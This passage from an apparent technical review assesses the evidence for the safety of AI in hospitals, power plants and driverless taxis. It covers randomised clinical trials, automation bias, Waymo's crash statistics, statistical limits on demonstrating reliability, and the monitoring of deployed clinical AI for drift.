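| CT scan | 53 days | 53 days |
| Urgent lung cancer referral | 14 days | 15 days |
| Lung cancer diagnosis | 44 days | 46 days |
| Start of cancer treatment | 76 days | 72.5 days |

Only the difference in reporting time was statistically significant. The typical wait for a CT scan was longer than the wait for a diagnosis because many of the scans were unrelated to the X-ray. Among CT scans done within 14 days, the median wait was eight days in both groups.

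Prioritisation saved 13 hours in a process that took more than six weeks. Woznitza and colleagues think this was too little to affect the later steps, probably because the hospitals lacked the capacity to report immediately and arrange further tests. In their earlier, smaller study, radiographers read the X-ray at once and sent patients straight for a CT scan, and the median time to diagnosis fell from 63 days to 32. LungIMPACT did not change the rest of the process, so that it could isolate the effect of the AI. Only 88 CT scans took place on the same day as the X-ray with prioritisation, and 84 without.

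The trial does not show that AI is useless for chest X-rays, because staff had its findings on both kinds of day. It also can't rule out a modest effect on time to diagnosis, which could plausibly have been anywhere from 17% shorter to 16% longer. Still, a manager who bought the software to speed up diagnosis might have taken the faster reports as proof that it worked.

An alert can help more when a team is ready to act on it. In a trial that Sánchez describes, four stroke centres switched at different times to software that alerts the team to a blocked artery through a group messaging system. The time until doctors began removing the clot fell by about 11 minutes among 243 treated patients. The researchers designed the trial to measure delays, so it cannot show whether patients recovered better. It also cannot show how much of the time saved was due to the messaging alone.

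### Language models and risk alerts

In a trial by Goh and colleagues, 50 doctors worked through difficult written cases, randomly assigned to use either their usual resources alone or those resources plus the language model GPT-4. Sánchez reports a median score of 76% with the model and 74% without it. The true difference could plausibly be anywhere from four points worse to eight points better with the model. GPT-4 alone scored 92% on the same cases.

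The researchers suggested that the doctors may have written poor prompts or dismissed correct answers that contradicted their first impression, but did not test either idea. Another explanation, from Sánchez, is that a radiologist can check a marked spot on a mammogram by looking at it, whereas checking a diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. If so, a better model may not help much on its own, because doctors still couldn't tell when to trust it. Newer models are much stronger than GPT-4, so the trial's results are little guide to how well they would do without a doctor. And because the cases were written summaries, nobody had to find out from a patient which facts mattered.

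Many more hospitals use risk scores for sepsis or deterioration than language models for diagnosis, yet studies of these scores often measure only their accuracy. *Performance of predictive AI-based clinical decision support systems across clinical domains* (Waldock, Guni and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 50 studies of predictive tools from 17 specialties. Only 24% involved deploying the tool prospectively, and 64% reported only technical measures. One study tested a model for predicting deterioration in 10,422 patients on heart wards. Given one patient who got worse and one who did not, the model would give the first a higher risk score about 73% of the time. A hospital can't tell from this whether using the model would help its nurses reach more patients in time.

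Xu, Veillard and Kong (2026), in *AI for Health Care Quality and Patient Safety*, found measures of workflow or process in only 13 of the 275 publications they examined in detail. Neither review is a complete count, because Waldock and colleagues searched only up to December 2024, and Xu and colleagues examined a small, prioritised selection from more than 43,000 search results. To show that an alert makes wards safer, a trial would need to randomise wards or patients, compare outcomes such as deaths and time to treatment, and record false alarms, which take nurses away from other patients.

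### How well people catch an AI's mistakes

Most hospital AI relies on a clinician to catch its errors. In an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on the standard scale for how suspicious a finding is. They saw a suggested rating for each, supposedly from a new AI product, although the researchers had made the suggestions up. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. Sánchez gives these results:

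| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the most experienced radiologists were wrong more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. For comparison, HSE expects an operator to fail about one time in ten. However, the experiment does not show how the radiologists would have rated the same images without a suggestion, and their ratings had no consequences for patients. The figures are even harder to apply to a clinic because so many of the suggestions were wrong, which might have made the radiologists more suspicious than they would be at work, where wrong suggestions are rare and easier to overlook.

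Clinicians can also be misled when the AI fails to flag a cancer. In an eye-tracking study, ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. When the AI had missed a cancer, their median sensitivity fell from 71% without prompts to 39% with them. The study was small, and its cases included far more AI errors than a clinic would see, but a low risk score in MASAI could have a similar effect on a radiologist reading alone. MASAI's interval cancer rate is reassuring because it reflects both the cancers missed in this way and those the software helped to find.

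Training may not be enough to prevent these errors. In another randomised trial, 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on AI worked through six written cases with suggestions from a language model. Those given suggestions with serious errors in three of the cases reasoned less accurately than those given unmodified suggestions. Every doctor had taken the course, so the trial can't show whether untrained doctors would have done worse. In a different experiment, wrong advice reduced doctors' accuracy about as much when they believed it came from a human expert as when they believed it came from AI.

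People also sometimes reject correct advice. In LungIMPACT, 53 of the 558 patients with lung cancer had an X-ray that the AI marked as abnormal and the radiology report described as normal. Their median wait for a diagnosis was 106 days, compared with 38 days when both found something abnormal. Woznitza and colleagues know of only a few clear mistakes by the staff. The AI had also flagged thousands of X-rays on which expert reviewers found nothing to act on, so following every flag would have sent many healthy people for scans. Radiology reports identified abnormalities in 22 patients whose X-rays the AI had marked as normal.

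### Unaided colonoscopy after AI arrives

During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and AI can mark possible ones on the screen in real time. Sánchez describes two randomised trials in which AI increased the share of patients found to have at least one adenoma, from 40.4% to 54.8% in one and from 20.3% to 29.1% in the other. In the first trial, small adenomas accounted for most of the increase. Neither trial measured whether fewer patients later developed cancer.

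In a Polish study published in 2025, Budzyń and colleagues used records from four centres that had introduced AI into routine colonoscopy. They compared procedures done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. The 19 doctors, all experienced, found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients before (28.4%) and in 145 of 648 after (22.4%). The plausible range for this fall of six percentage points is 1.6 to 10.5, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it.

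One possibility is that the doctors had begun to rely on the software and searched less carefully without it. But the study was observational, and other things may have changed at the same time:

- The later patients may have had fewer adenomas. Once a centre has AI, for example, its doctors may use it for the patients they consider most at risk and examine the others without it.
- The seasons differed, and with them perhaps the staff, the workload and the reasons for referral.
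- Detection rates may already have been falling before the AI arrived.

The association remained after the researchers adjusted for some differences between the patients, but they could adjust only for what the centres had recorded. A comparison with centres that had not introduced AI would have helped, because a similar fall there would have pointed to another cause. Even if the AI did cause the fall, three months of data cannot show whether it lasts. The doctors may also have made less effort in the procedures that no longer had AI, rather than lost skill.

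Suppose, though, that AI raises the adenoma detection rate by nine to 14 percentage points when it is on, and that doctors' reliance on it lowers the rate by six points when it is off. A centre would then find more adenomas overall if it used AI in at least 30 to 40% of its colonoscopies. This estimate is rough because the figures come from different patients. The loss of skill would still matter in a centre that uses AI for every procedure, because the doctor is the fallback when the software fails. The safety case would then need evidence of how well doctors perform without AI once they are used to it, and Sánchez found only this one study that measured this directly.

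### What trials miss

Even large trials can miss rare harms. If none of the 53,043 women in MASAI's AI group had suffered a particular serious harm, its true rate could still be as high as about one in 17,700, at 95% confidence. That would be as many as 56 women a year in a programme that screens a million annually. Trials can also miss slow changes, such as a loss of skill, because many end before these would appear.

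Software can change before a trial's results are published. MASAI tested version 1.7.0 of Transpara on women screened in 2021 and 2022, and the interval cancer results appeared in January 2026. LungIMPACT used one fixed version of its software throughout, which kept the comparison consistent but limits the results to that version. A later version may be better on average but worse for some patients. Users also change. In MASAI, the increase in cancer detection was 20% among the first 80,000 women and 29% in the full trial, and Hernström and colleagues suggest that the radiologists had learned to work with the software and come to trust it more.

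A hospital also has to judge whether it resembles the trial sites. All the MASAI sites were in one region and used the same make of mammography machine. Of the 16 radiologists, 11 read more than 5,000 screening examinations a year. The programme called back about 2% of women, a low rate by international standards. Where one radiologist already reads each scan, as is usual in the United States, there is no second reading to eliminate, so the trial's central comparison does not apply. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload*, MASAI was the only randomised trial of AI in mammography screening to have reported results, so no second trial has shown whether its findings hold elsewhere.

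### Simulators and shadow operation

Power stations, chemical plants and airlines seldom have such trials, mainly because accidents are rare. Suppose a plant has one accident in 10,000 years and an AI system would halve that rate. To have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement, a trial would need about 65 accidents, which would take nearly 900,000 plant-years. MASAI, by comparison, recorded 600 cancers in 20 months of screening. There are also too few plants for random assignment to even out their differences in design, staff and age. In MASAI, 172 women opted out, but people living near a chemical plant couldn't opt out of a trial there.

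Plants and airlines can run randomised experiments in simulators instead. Several crews face the same emergency, and some are randomly assigned to have the AI. Researchers can then compare how quickly and how well the crews respond, including when the AI's advice is wrong. Simulators can also produce faults that a real crew may never meet. But crews in a simulator expect trouble, and they face only the faults that someone anticipated.

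In shadow operation, the AI runs on live data while people and existing equipment carry on as before. Nobody acts on its output, so its mistakes do no harm. Engineers record what it would have done and later compare this with what the operators did and what happened. NATS did this in its runway trial at Heathrow. Live data expose the AI to conditions that a test set may lack, such as dirty lenses, missing readings and unusual weather.

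Shadow operation is much better at measuring false alarms than missed emergencies. Suppose a company runs the AI pump trip in shadow on 50 pumps for two years. From those 100 pump-years, the company will learn how often the AI would have shut down a healthy pump. But if each pump fails about once in ten years, it will see only about ten real failures. Even if the AI detects all ten, its true miss rate could be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence.

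A controller is harder to test this way than an alarm. If the AI would open a valve but the operator keeps it closed, the plant's next readings reflect the operator's choice. The test therefore can't show whether small errors in the AI's commands would build up. Engineers can estimate the effects of the AI's commands with a simulation. They can also have operators approve each command at first, as ENEOS did at Yokkaichi.

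Shadow operation also can't reveal automation bias, because nobody sees the output. Once a plant begins showing operators the AI's advice, it could use LungIMPACT's method and display the advice only on randomly chosen shifts. Accidents would be far too rare to compare, but operators respond to alarms every day, so a few months might be enough to show whether they respond faster with the advice and whether they have become slower without it.

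## Crash and failure rates in road operation

Accidents in power stations and chemical plants are too rare for operating experience to show quickly whether AI has made these sites safer. Police record millions of road crashes a year, and Waymo publishes how far its driverless taxis have travelled, so roads are the best place to find out how much operating experience can prove about safety.

### How many miles it takes

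Suppose a car has the same small probability p of a fatal crash in every mile, regardless of what happened earlier. The chance of driving n miles without one is (1 − p)ⁿ, or about e^(−pn). If that chance is below 5%, a clean record would be surprising for a car with a rate of p or worse, so an engineer can say with 95% confidence that the true rate is lower. Setting e^(−pn) = 0.05 gives pn = ln 20, or about 3, so n ≈ 3/p. The same formula gave the 300 pump failures needed to test a trip.

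In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, calculated how far driverless cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. US roads then had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that it was at least as safe as human drivers. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years.

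The required mileage has hardly changed. *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic* (2026), from the US road safety regulator NHTSA, puts the 2025 rate at 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles, which requires 272 million miles. Potter's *US Road Deaths Drop To One Of Their Lowest Levels In History* gives the agency's rate for the first half of 2026 as 1.02, which would raise the requirement to 294 million. As human driving gets safer, a driverless fleet has to drive further to show that it is as safe.

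A large fleet may not stay free of deaths, because other drivers will crash into its vehicles. With one death, the formula becomes 4.7/p, or about 431 million miles at the 2025 rate. With two, it becomes 6.3/p, or 572 million. A modest improvement takes many more miles to demonstrate. A fleet that truly had 20% fewer deaths per mile than human drivers would need more than ten billion miles for an 80% chance of showing that it was better at all.

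Less severe crashes happen more often, so they give an answer sooner. The rates for non-fatal outcomes below are Waymo's estimates for human drivers in its cities, while the fatality rate covers all US roads:

| Outcome | Human rate per million miles | Miles without one for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 3.77 | 0.8 million |
| Airbag deployment | 1.61 | 1.9 million |
| Serious injury or death | 0.21 | 14 million |
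| Death | 0.011 | 272 million |

A good record on minor crashes is only indirect evidence about deaths. A car that has no minor crashes could still have a rare fault that makes it fail to detect a pedestrian at 45 miles an hour. Predicting deaths from injuries assumes that the ratio of deaths to injuries is about the same for automated cars as for human drivers.

### Littlewood and Strigini's limit

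Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini explained in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993) why testing can't show that software meets the strictest safety targets. For the most critical systems, the target is about one dangerous failure in a billion hours. By the 3/p formula, engineers would need three billion hours without a failure, which would take about 340,000 years with one copy running continuously, or 340 years with 1,000 copies.

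Their argument also gives a way to predict reliability. If an engineer knows nothing about the failure rate beforehand and treats all rates as equally likely, then after t hours without a failure, the chance of surviving another s hours is t/(t + s). After 1,000 hours without a failure, the system has only a 50% chance of getting through the next 1,000. For a 99% chance, it must already have run without failure for 99 times as long as the period ahead.

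Littlewood and Strigini also considered evidence other than testing, such as good development methods, experience with similar products and mathematical proof. They found it valuable, but not enough to support a claim about a billion hours of operation after only a few years of testing. The test conditions would also have to match those in service throughout. Their conclusion is a reason to use designs that do not need such extreme reliability from one complex program, which is the purpose of the guards and fallback controllers described earlier.

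Road safety is a much easier target. At 25 miles an hour, the fatality rate for human drivers is one death in about 3.6 million hours of driving, nearly 300 times the rate of one in a billion hours. Unlike makers of reactor trip systems, operators of a large taxi fleet can collect that much experience.

### Combining prior evidence with miles

The 3/p formula leaves out all that engineers learned before the first public mile, but Bayesian statistics can include it. An assessor first states how likely each possible crash rate is, then updates those probabilities as the miles accumulate. However, nobody can honestly state a probability for every possible rate, and probabilities chosen for mathematical convenience may be too optimistic.

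*Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) uses a more cautious version called conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor makes only a limited claim, such as "I am 90% confident that the crash rate is no higher than ε". The method then considers every set of prior probabilities that fits this claim and uses the one that gives the least confidence in the car.

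If there have been no crashes, the worst case is easy to find. The 90% sits exactly at ε, the highest rate the claim allows. The other 10% sits just above the maximum acceptable rate p, where an unsafe car is hardest to tell from a safe one. Writing θ for the assessor's initial confidence, the confidence after n clean miles that the rate is no higher than p is:

θe^(−εn) / (θe^(−εn) + (1 − θ)e^(−pn))

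If p is the 2025 human fatality rate and ε is a tenth of it, an assessor who starts 90% confident needs about 75 million miles without a fatality to reach 95% confidence, instead of the 272 million the simple formula requires. More sceptical assessors need more than the formula requires, with 297 million miles for one who starts 50% confident and 519 million for one who starts 10% confident.

*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), which extends the method, concludes that even limited prior knowledge can support useful claims. That knowledge has to come from sources such as hazard analysis, simulation and track tests. In the most favourable example, the miles driven raise confidence only from 90% to 95%, so the case depends mainly on whether the original 90% was justified, and reviewers should spend more time on that figure than on the mileage.

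### What US crash reports collect and omit

Since 2021, NHTSA has required companies to report crashes in which automation was active within 30 seconds of the impact. The requirement covers driverless cars and systems that steer and control speed while a driver supervises. At first, operators of driverless cars had to report any contact, however slight. In June 2025 the agency raised the damage threshold closer to the one for ordinary police reports.

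The crash reports need a lot of work before they can support a comparison. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) started with 1,692 records of crashes from July 2021 to December 2024, which described only 977 separate incidents. They removed incidents on private property, those with a person driving and those that weren't really crashes, which left 736 usable cases. After reading each account, they judged that a reasonable person would or might have reported 159 of these to police if the car had no expensive sensors and no company name on its side.

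The reports also omit much of what a safety researcher needs:

- They do not give the miles driven, so nobody can calculate a crash rate from them alone.
- They do not reliably show whether a person or the automation was in control immediately before the impact, or whether a remote worker was steering the car or only advising it.
- Their injury categories differ from those in police reports.
- Companies can black out the whole description of a crash.

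Waymo publishes its driverless mileage voluntarily. Other companies publish little or nothing, so Teoh and colleagues could not calculate comparable rates for them. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) instead compares the types of crash that driverless cars and people have. This method works for every company that files reports, but it cannot show whether any company's cars crash less often than people do.

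In June 2026 NHTSA withdrew its proposal for a voluntary safety and transparency scheme for automated vehicles, according to Mondaq's *NHTSA Proposes Updates To Federal Brake Standards For Autonomous Vehicles*. The scheme might have produced better information, but it will not go ahead for now.

### Waymo's record

Waymo compares its crashes in five cities with the number that average human drivers would have had over the same distance. By the end of June 2026, the comparison covered 271.3 million miles driven with nobody at the wheel: 92 million in Phoenix, 82 million in the San Francisco Bay Area, 67 million in Los Angeles, 21 million in Austin and 9 million in Atlanta. Waymo counts every crash in which its car was hit or hit something, whoever was at fault.

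| Outcome | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction (95% range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% (85–99%) |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% (77–85%) |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% (79–85%) |
| Injury crash with a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% (84–97%) |
| Injury crash with a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% (74–94%) |
| Injury crash with a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% (63–92%) |

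The counts and ranges are derived from Waymo's published figures. The ranges cover only chance variation in Waymo's own crashes and treat the human figures as exact, so the real uncertainty is larger. The estimated reduction in serious injuries was 92% after 170 million miles and 94% after 220 million, but the second total includes the miles in the first, and the difference is too small to show that the cars improved.

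The human figures come from police records and official mileage for passenger vehicles in the same counties, excluding freeways. Waymo's researchers gave more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. They also increased the human figure for injuries, because about a third of injury crashes are not reported to police.

Crash-rate comparisons can mislead if they mix up crashes and crashed vehicles. In 2022, US police recorded about 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles, or 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. A taxi company counts each of its own cars that crashes, so comparing its rate with 1.9 would make an average fleet look almost twice as dangerous as it is.

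Waymo's researchers have published peer-reviewed studies using similar methods. Over 7.1 million miles, the researchers found that Waymo's vehicles had 80% fewer injury crashes and 55% fewer police-reported crashes than human drivers. A later paper covered 56.7 million miles and 11 types of crash. In that paper, Waymo reports 92% fewer injury crashes with pedestrians and 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections.

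Teoh and colleagues provide the most independent check, although their study is still a preprint. Waymo's cars had 64 crashes that a person might have reported to police in about 50 million driverless miles. That rate of 1.28 per million miles was 68% lower than the 4.06 for human drivers in the same areas, with a plausible range of 60 to 75%. For crashes with non-fatal injuries, the reduction was 81% (68 to 89%).

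Some results are too uncertain to use. Waymo's cars had three crashes with cyclists, so their true rate of such crashes could be anywhere from 62% lower than that of human drivers to nearly four times as high. Waymo's cars were struck from behind 40% less often, but that could be due to chance.

### Is the comparison fair?

A benchmark based on average human drivers includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone, and Streetsblog USA (2026) calls this bar far too low. Drunk drivers were involved in about 30% of US road deaths in 2024. Leaving out those deaths would lower that year's fatality rate from 1.19 to roughly 0.83 per 100 million miles, if drunk drivers account for few of the miles.

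Waymo replies that the average driver is the right comparison for judging how its service changes safety on today's roads. That is reasonable if its taxis replace average drivers, but the benefit is smaller if they mostly replace sober professional drivers. Waymo says no public data are good enough to test this across a wide range of outcomes. Teoh and colleagues accept the average as a useful benchmark, but add that a car that beats it isn't necessarily safe.

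Critics quoted in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) also object that Waymo compares new cars full of sensors with a fleet that includes old ones, and suspect that the results mainly show the value of automatic braking. A study of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles makes this unlikely. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises its results: Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than the general driving population and 90% fewer than drivers of recent models. Automatic braking also mainly prevents rear-end crashes, which account for only 81 of the 841 injury crashes that Waymo says it avoided, compared with 389 for crashes between vehicles at intersections.

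The adjustment for the mix of roads is harder to assess. Busy city centres have more crashes per mile than suburbs, so Waymo is right to adjust for where its cars drive, but in San Francisco the adjustment seems very large. Waymo's benchmark there is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues found 1.27 for the wider urban area. Correcting their figure for unreported crashes raises it to about 1.9, whereas the same correction almost exactly reconciles the two benchmarks in Phoenix and Los Angeles. Most of the remaining gap in San Francisco probably comes from the weighting towards dense streets.

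With a San Francisco benchmark of 1.9, Waymo's injury reduction there would be about 64% instead of 90%. Using the IIHS benchmarks in all four cities, without correcting for location or unreported crashes, would lower the overall reduction to roughly half. This comparison is unfair to Waymo because it counts every alleged injury in Waymo's reports but only police-reported injuries in the benchmarks. Since it still shows a reduction, the direction of the result is much more certain than the 82% figure.

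Under-reporting also affects the study by Teoh and colleagues, who judged which Waymo crashes a person would have reported rather than assuming how many human crashes go unreported. Two of the three researchers had to agree, and they counted every "maybe" against Waymo. The smallest clear reduction they found was 35%, for all crashes in San Francisco, though Streetsblog USA notes that this may reflect inconsistencies in what people report to police.

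Neither study can adjust for everything that affects crash rates. For example, crashes are more frequent late at night, but human mileage is not available by time of day. None of the cities gets much snow.

Empty taxis also lower the injury rate without any better driving, because they have nobody inside to injure. About half of Waymo's cars in the crashes that Teoh and colleagues examined were empty, and Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports that nearly half of Waymo's miles in California carry no passenger. Empty cars can't explain the whole result, since airbags deploy in them too and airbag crashes fell by 82%. But if half the miles are driven without a passenger, Waymo has about 1.3 injury crashes for every million miles with a passenger on board, twice its published rate.

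Waymo has an obvious interest in the results. Its analysts chose the methods, and it worked with the reinsurer Swiss Re on the insurance study. Phil Koopman, a safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, has argued that summary figures can serve as publicity and play down unusual failures, traffic jams and minor incidents, according to Infobae. Waymo responds that outsiders can download its data and repeat the calculations. Teoh and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in their own analysis, but they still had to use mileage supplied by Waymo.

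### Fatal crashes

The evidence about deaths is much weaker. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes in Waymo's first 50 million driverless miles. Human-driven vehicles in the same areas were involved in about 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, which would mean 1.1 over that distance. A fleet no safer than human drivers would have a one-in-three chance of recording none.

That human rate is twice the national death rate, partly because a fatal crash between two cars counts once for each car. At that higher rate, a fleet would need about 136 million miles without a fatal crash, rather than 272 million, to show that it matched human drivers on these streets.

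Waymo has since driven much further, but its record now includes a fatal crash. A motorcyclist died in September 2025 after hitting the back of one of its cars and then being struck by another vehicle, according to *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans*. The crash counts in the statistics even though a rear-end collision is weak evidence of how well the taxi was driving.

The latest comparison includes three Waymo crashes with serious injuries or deaths, so at most three were fatal. At the rate found by Teoh and colleagues, human drivers would have had about six fatal crashes over the same distance. A fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have as few fatal crashes as Waymo about 2% of the time if only one of Waymo's was fatal, and 15% of the time if all three were. Three may also be an undercount, because Waymo classifies injuries from police reports, which it cannot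 always obtain.

Waymo says it has driven too few miles for a statistically significant result on deaths, and it does not publish a separate comparison for them. Instead, it cites a simulation of past fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who started them, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is some reason to expect fewer deaths, but a simulation of past crashes can include only those that human drivers have already had.

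### Braking and steering assistance

Automatic emergency braking has been in use long enough for researchers to measure its effect directly by comparing similar cars with and without it. This removes many of the differences between a taxi fleet and the public. Waymo estimates that emergency braking prevents about half of the crashes in which a car runs into the one in front. Since these are about a quarter of all crashes, it would prevent around one crash in eight. Waymo cites the figure to show how much more its own cars can do, so it has no reason to exaggerate it.

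Emergency braking can still fail in difficult conditions. A 2024 US rule requires new cars to avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at up to 62 miles an hour and to detect pedestrians in both daylight and darkness, according to National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*. NHTSA forecast that the rule would save at least 360 lives a year, about 1% of current road deaths.

In November 2026 NHTSA proposed moving the deadline for automatic emergency braking from 2029 to 2031. Its tests of 2025 models had shown that the systems perform poorly at high speed and in low light, as reported in CollisionWeek's *NHTSA Proposes Two-Year Extension of Automatic Emergency Braking Deadline* (2026). Land Line's *NHTSA* describes complaints that some lorries braked when there was no obstacle and occasionally stopped in a traffic lane.

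Much less is known about systems that steer and control speed while the driver supervises. Tesla accounts for most of the crash reports, but *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) attributes this more to the size of Tesla's fleet than to a higher risk per mile. The federal reports do not include how many miles drivers covered with these systems on.

Comparing a system's crash rate with the average for all driving could mislead. In an invented example, drivers have one crash per million miles on motorways and four on city streets, and a steering system changes neither rate. If 90% of the miles driven with the system are on motorways, it has 1.3 crashes per million miles. If all driving is split equally between the two kinds of road, the average is 2.5. The system appears to nearly halve the crash rate because it is used mostly on motorways.

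A fair study would compare the same roads, cars and drivers with the system available and unavailable. It would also include crashes that happen just after the driver takes over. Otherwise, a system that handed back control shortly before a crash would look safer than it is.

### New software and new cities

Waymo's 271 million miles come from many versions of its software. An update can fix one weakness and introduce another, so miles with the old version are only indirect evidence about the new one. If engineers treated each release as an entirely new system, they would have to restart the mileage count at zero.

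Waymo argues that separating the data by software version would shrink the samples and make the statistics less precise. It adds that recent miles make up most of the total because the fleet has grown so fast. Combining the versions is a fair way to assess whether the service as a whole has reduced crashes. To assess whether a new version is safe to release, Waymo relies on testing and a safety case, then uses the road record as a later check.

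Road data are slow to show changes in the rate of serious crashes. Waymo now drives about 50 million autonomous miles a quarter, according to El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026). At its past rate, it should have about 0.55 crashes with a serious injury or death in that distance. If an update made such crashes four times as common, there would be about 2.2 a quarter, but even without a change, two or more would occur by chance in about 10% of quarters. Minor crashes and sudden braking would probably reveal a problem sooner, provided they have the same cause as the serious crashes.

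Staged release limits the harm while engineers find out how often a new system crashes. A company can start a new version on a few cars, or a new service on a few streets, and expand only if the results are good. The 3/p formula gives a rough limit for each stage. After n miles without a crash, the crash rate could still be as high as 3/n per mile, so the next m miles could bring up to 3m/n crashes. To keep that number at one or fewer, the next stage should cover no more than a third as many miles as have been driven so far without a crash.

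Waymo drove about 70,000 driverless miles in San Francisco in 2022 and 13.5 million in 2024. If its cars had been ten times as likely per mile as human drivers to have an injury crash, they would have had about one such crash in 2022 and more than 170 in 2024. With so few miles in 2022, a year without injury crashes would have been very weak evidence that its cars were safe.

In a new city, Waymo first has people drive the cars to map the streets, then runs tests with specialists, and only later starts a commercial service. El Español reports plans for Madrid in 2027 and Toronto in 2028. Toronto's winters would expose the cars to conditions very different from those behind the present figures. Herd and colleagues warn that one overall failure rate can hide poor performance in particular conditions, so even many miles driven in Phoenix would be weak evidence of safety in a snowstorm.

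## Monitoring deployed clinical systems for drift and change

A hospital's AI can drift when a new scanner arrives or treatment changes, and staff may not notice. Runtime monitors check single results within seconds, but to find out whether a tool still works, a hospital has to compare many results, collected over weeks or months, with the patients' actual conditions.

Researchers have published little about how hospitals monitor deployed clinical AI for drift and change. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026) screened 628 publications and found 18 relevant studies. Only a few of these followed a tool in live use, mostly in radiology.

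### What a hospital has to record and compare

A hospital that uses AI to look for bleeding in the brain on CT scans can record the AI's input, output and software version for every scan. It can also count the scans that should have reached the AI but did not. This count matters because if one scanner stops sending its images, the AI's accuracy on the rest may not change. El Arab and colleagues describe a monitoring programme by Cook and colleagues that tracked routing failures as well as wrong results, and led staff to change the routing rules and replace a model.

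The hospital then needs the true outcome. It could use the radiologist's report, but a radiologist who has seen the AI's result may repeat its mistake. An independent second reading is better evidence but takes more work. The hospital also has to check scans that the AI called normal. If ten of the day's 500 scans show a bleed and the AI flags nine, a hospital that reviews only flagged scans won't find the tenth, so it can't calculate sensitivity, though it can count false alarms. In a skin-lesion service studied by Thomas and colleagues, consultants gave a second reading and staff tracked patients who came back.

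An overall figure can hide a serious problem in one group. If sensitivity falls from 90% to 60% for a group that accounts for a tenth of the bleeds, the hospital's overall figure falls only to 87%. Hospitals therefore need separate results by site, scanner, age and other patient characteristics. One study in the review found that false alarms varied with the scanner's manufacturer and flaws in the images.

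The choice of measure also affects whether monitoring detects a change. A model can lose calibration, meaning its scores become too high or too low, while still ranking patients in the right order. If every score doubles, the sickest patients still come first, but many more patients cross the alert threshold. Chi and colleagues found that calibration could deteriorate while a model's ability to rank patients stayed fairly stable.

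Before the tool goes live, the hospital should decide which results will trigger an investigation and which will stop its use. Investigators can start with missing data and software versions, then look at changes in equipment, patients and working practice. Depending on the cause, the hospital can repair a connection, change the alert threshold, ask for a retrained model or withdraw the tool. There is little published guidance on the exact limits. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026) examined 25 reviews and found that they consistently recommended monitoring, but that methods, action thresholds and corrective responses were poorly standardised.

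### How long it takes to detect a fall

Suppose the AI's sensitivity was 90% when the hospital accepted it, and the hospital wants to know if it falls to 80%. The hospital accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real fall. The usual formula for the number of confirmed positive cases is:

n = [(1.645 × √(0.9 × 0.1) + 0.842 × √(0.8 × 0.2)) / (0.9 − 0.8)]² ≈ 69

The numbers 1.645 and 0.842 are the values from the normal distribution for a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real fall in sensitivity. Among 69 real bleeds, the AI should miss about seven if its sensitivity is still about 90%, and about 14 if it has fallen to 80%. The hospital could investigate once it counts 12 misses. Because misses come in whole numbers, this rule can't match both targets exactly. It has about a 4% chance of a false alarm and a 75% chance of detecting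 the fall.

The time needed to collect 69 cases depends on how many scans the hospital does and how many it checks. Here 2% of scans show a bleed:

| Scans a day | Share checked | Confirmed bleeds a day | Time to reach 69 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | All | 10 | One week |
| 50 | All | 1 | Over two months |
| 50 | A randomly chosen tenth | 0.1 | Nearly two years |

In the last row, the hospital will have scanned about 690 patients with a bleed before it can tell whether the AI's sensitivity has fallen. If sensitivity fell at the start, the AI will have missed about 69 more of these patients than it would have at 90%. Radiologists may have caught most of the missed bleeds, but a hospital that relies on the AI to put urgent scans first could have treated these patients later.

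Results for a patient group take even longer. If a group accounts for a tenth of the bleeds, the large hospital needs ten weeks and the small one nearly two years, even if both check every scan. Testing more often does not solve the problem, because a weekly test with a 5% false alarm rate will produce two or three false alarms a year even when the tool works well. A hospital can demand stronger evidence before acting, but it will then take longer to detect a real fall in performance.

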